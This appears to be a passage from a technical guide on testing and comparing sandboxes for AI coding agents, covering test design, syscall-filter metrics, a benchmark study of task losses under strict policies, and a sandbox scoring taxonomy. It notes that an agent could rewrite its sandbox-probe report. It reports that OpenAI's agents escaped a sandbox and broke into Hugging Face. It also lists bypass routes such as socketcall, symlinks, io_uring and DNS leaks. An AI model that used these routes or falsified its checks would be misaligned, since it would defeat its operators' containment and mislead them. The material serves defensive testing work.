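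The two operations in a pair should differ only in the property the policy checks. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a guide to running agents on Google's cloud, includes a script that makes two web requests. The request to Google's home page should succeed, and the request to 169.254.169.254, an internal address where cloud machines can obtain credentials, should fail. If both fail, the likely cause is a broken network rather than the policy.

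It also helps to run each forbidden operation once without the sandbox, using decoys and amounts of memory that the machine can spare. If the operation fails there too, perhaps because the test server is down or the decoy key is in the wrong folder, its failure inside the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox blocked it.

Results reported inside the sandbox can be misleading, so the tester should also check for effects outside it. For example, a test script may try to stop a process outside the sandbox by its process ID. If the sandbox has a separate process namespace, that ID may belong to a different process inside it. The script would then stop the wrong process and report success, even though the sandbox had worked. A network check can miss a real leak, because a connection may fail after the sandbox has already sent a DNS query containing private data. Only the owner of the DNS server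 would notice that query. To test credentials, the tester should use a server that is on the allowlist but has no right to the key, then check the server's log to see whether the proxy sent the real key or only the placeholder.

Testing an important restriction requires trying more than one forbidden operation. Docker's first fix for the Copy Fail flaw would have passed a test that requested the dangerous socket through `socket`, but not one that used `socketcall`. A tester could also try to reach the decoy key through a symbolic link and open an internet connection through io_uring.

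Tools such as *sandbox-probe*, from the security consultancy ControlPlane, automate part of this work. *sandbox-probe* runs inside a sandbox and reports which resources it can reach. To check a coding agent's built-in sandbox, the user asks the agent to run the tool. ControlPlane warns that the tool doesn't protect against an agent that rewrites the report. A launcher that runs the checks itself and stores the results outside the sandbox avoids this problem. It could run a few quick checks whenever a sandbox starts, and a full set after any change to the kernel, the container image or the policy.

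As with Sandlock's ten checks, passing doesn't show how well the rules hold up against an attacker.

### Measures for comparing policies

Once a policy works as written, the next problem is to decide whether it is better than another. Researchers use five main measures.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Number of system calls allowed | Which calls they are |
| Known kernel flaws made unreachable | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
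| Attacks stopped | How easily an attacker could adapt |
| Tasks broken | Tasks that succeed only with more time or money |
| Time added | Whether the delay matters for a whole task |

The number of system calls a filter allows is the easiest thing to measure and the least informative. Suppose two filters start from the same list of 300 calls, which doesn't include io_uring. Filter A removes 100 calls that set timers or return harmless information about the process, leaving 200. Filter B removes only `socket`, leaving 299. A script that starts with no open connections can read an SSH key under either filter, but it can open an internet connection and send the key away only under A, even though A allows fewer calls.

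Filter A could still protect better against a kernel bug if the bug is in the code behind one of the 100 removed calls.

One improvement is to count only the calls that attackers often use. Rossi and colleagues checked 17 such calls in each of nine server programs. A single filter for the whole run blocked 55.9% of these call-program pairs, and a narrower filter for the serving stage blocked 72.8%.

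To count the kernel flaws a sandbox makes unreachable, researchers must know which system calls lead to each flaw. Zhan and colleagues determined this by mapping the kernel functions each call can reach. Their static filters blocked access to 87 known flaws, including 50 that became unreachable from every program they analysed.

Averages can hide large differences between flaws, as they did for sysfilter. Thévenon and colleagues found that filters based on their analysis would protect an average of 90% of Debian programs against each of 36 flaws, but only 54% against one in the widely used call `setsockopt`. Most of these flaws already have patches, so the figures mainly give a rough idea of how a filter might do against undiscovered flaws.

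An attacker can often replace a blocked system call with an equivalent one, so the number of attacks stopped depends on whether the test accounts for these substitutes. Rajagopalan and colleagues counted an attack as stopped only if the filter blocked a call the attack needed and all its equivalents. Tests should also count completed tasks, because Llama Guard stopped most attacks in Joos and Pradel's comparison by blocking nearly all useful work.

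The time added to one system call can be a poor predictor of the time added to a task. In the mode that doesn't return errors to the program, Rossi and colleagues' tool SysComb raised the time for a `getpid` call by more than 80%, from 166 to 303 nanoseconds. The 90th-percentile response time of the DNS server Bind rose by only 5%, from about 313 to 328 milliseconds.

### Tasks that fail under a strict policy

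Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restrictions hindered 12 combinations of a model and its agent software. Each combination attempted 89 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times under each of three policies. The loosest gave the agent administrator rights, an open network and a writable filesystem. The next removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to an allowlist and made most of the filesystem read-only.

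Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and running costs rose by 16% to 167% across all 12 combinations. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost, so counting only completed tasks would have made the policy look nearly harmless for it.

Much of the drop in task completion came from removing administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, completed 71.9% of tasks with no restrictions, 56.6% as an ordinary user and 53.9% under the strictest policy. This matters for any launcher that sets `no_new_privs`, because the flag disables `sudo`.

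An agent can fail a task that the policy permits. The researchers found a permitted way to complete 82 of the 89 tasks, though they had to write new solutions for 32 of them because the benchmark's own no longer worked. The other seven were impossible under the strictest policy. The agents learned about the restrictions only through errors, so an agent given a description of its sandbox might do better.

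Faulty tests can make a policy look worse than it is. On one task involving the database SQLite, every agent scored 0% under the strictest policy on the benchmark's original check. The check had rejected valid solutions, and correcting it raised the success rate to 80.6%.

### A common scale for sandboxes

Products that call themselves sandboxes can be hard to compare because they control different things. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes scoring each one on seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 3 for how detailed its rules can be and one from 0 to 4 for how hard it is to bypass:

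| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open network |
| 1 | The code can ignore or bypass it | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the run | Seccomp or Landlock |
| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

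Separate scores for isolation and credentials make gaps between the two easy to find. For example, E2B, a service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets from environment variables.

The scale is a limited measure of safety. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the project's scoring guide, treats data theft as "addressed" if the file, network and credential layers each have a strength of at least 2. A proxy could meet that standard and still allow uploads to a public code-hosting site. The guide also scores optional protections as if they were on, with a note about the default, so a good score may describe a setting most users never enable.

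georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score for each layer. This assumes that the products work together, which isn't certain if, for example, one product's traffic bypasses the other's proxy. The project therefore offers a test program, `ast-probe`, that can run inside the combined sandbox. It has blind spots of its own. It can mistake a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel for a machine with no isolation, and it can't detect monitoring that takes place outside the sandbox.

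The taxonomy appeared in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder. The taxonomy is at version 1.0 and still under community review. It covers 26 products, but nearly all the scores are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests. The opinion piece tries to score the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped before they broke into Hugging Face, and finds that OpenAI has published too little about the sandbox's file and resource limits. It also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as shutting the agent down or replacing stolen keys.
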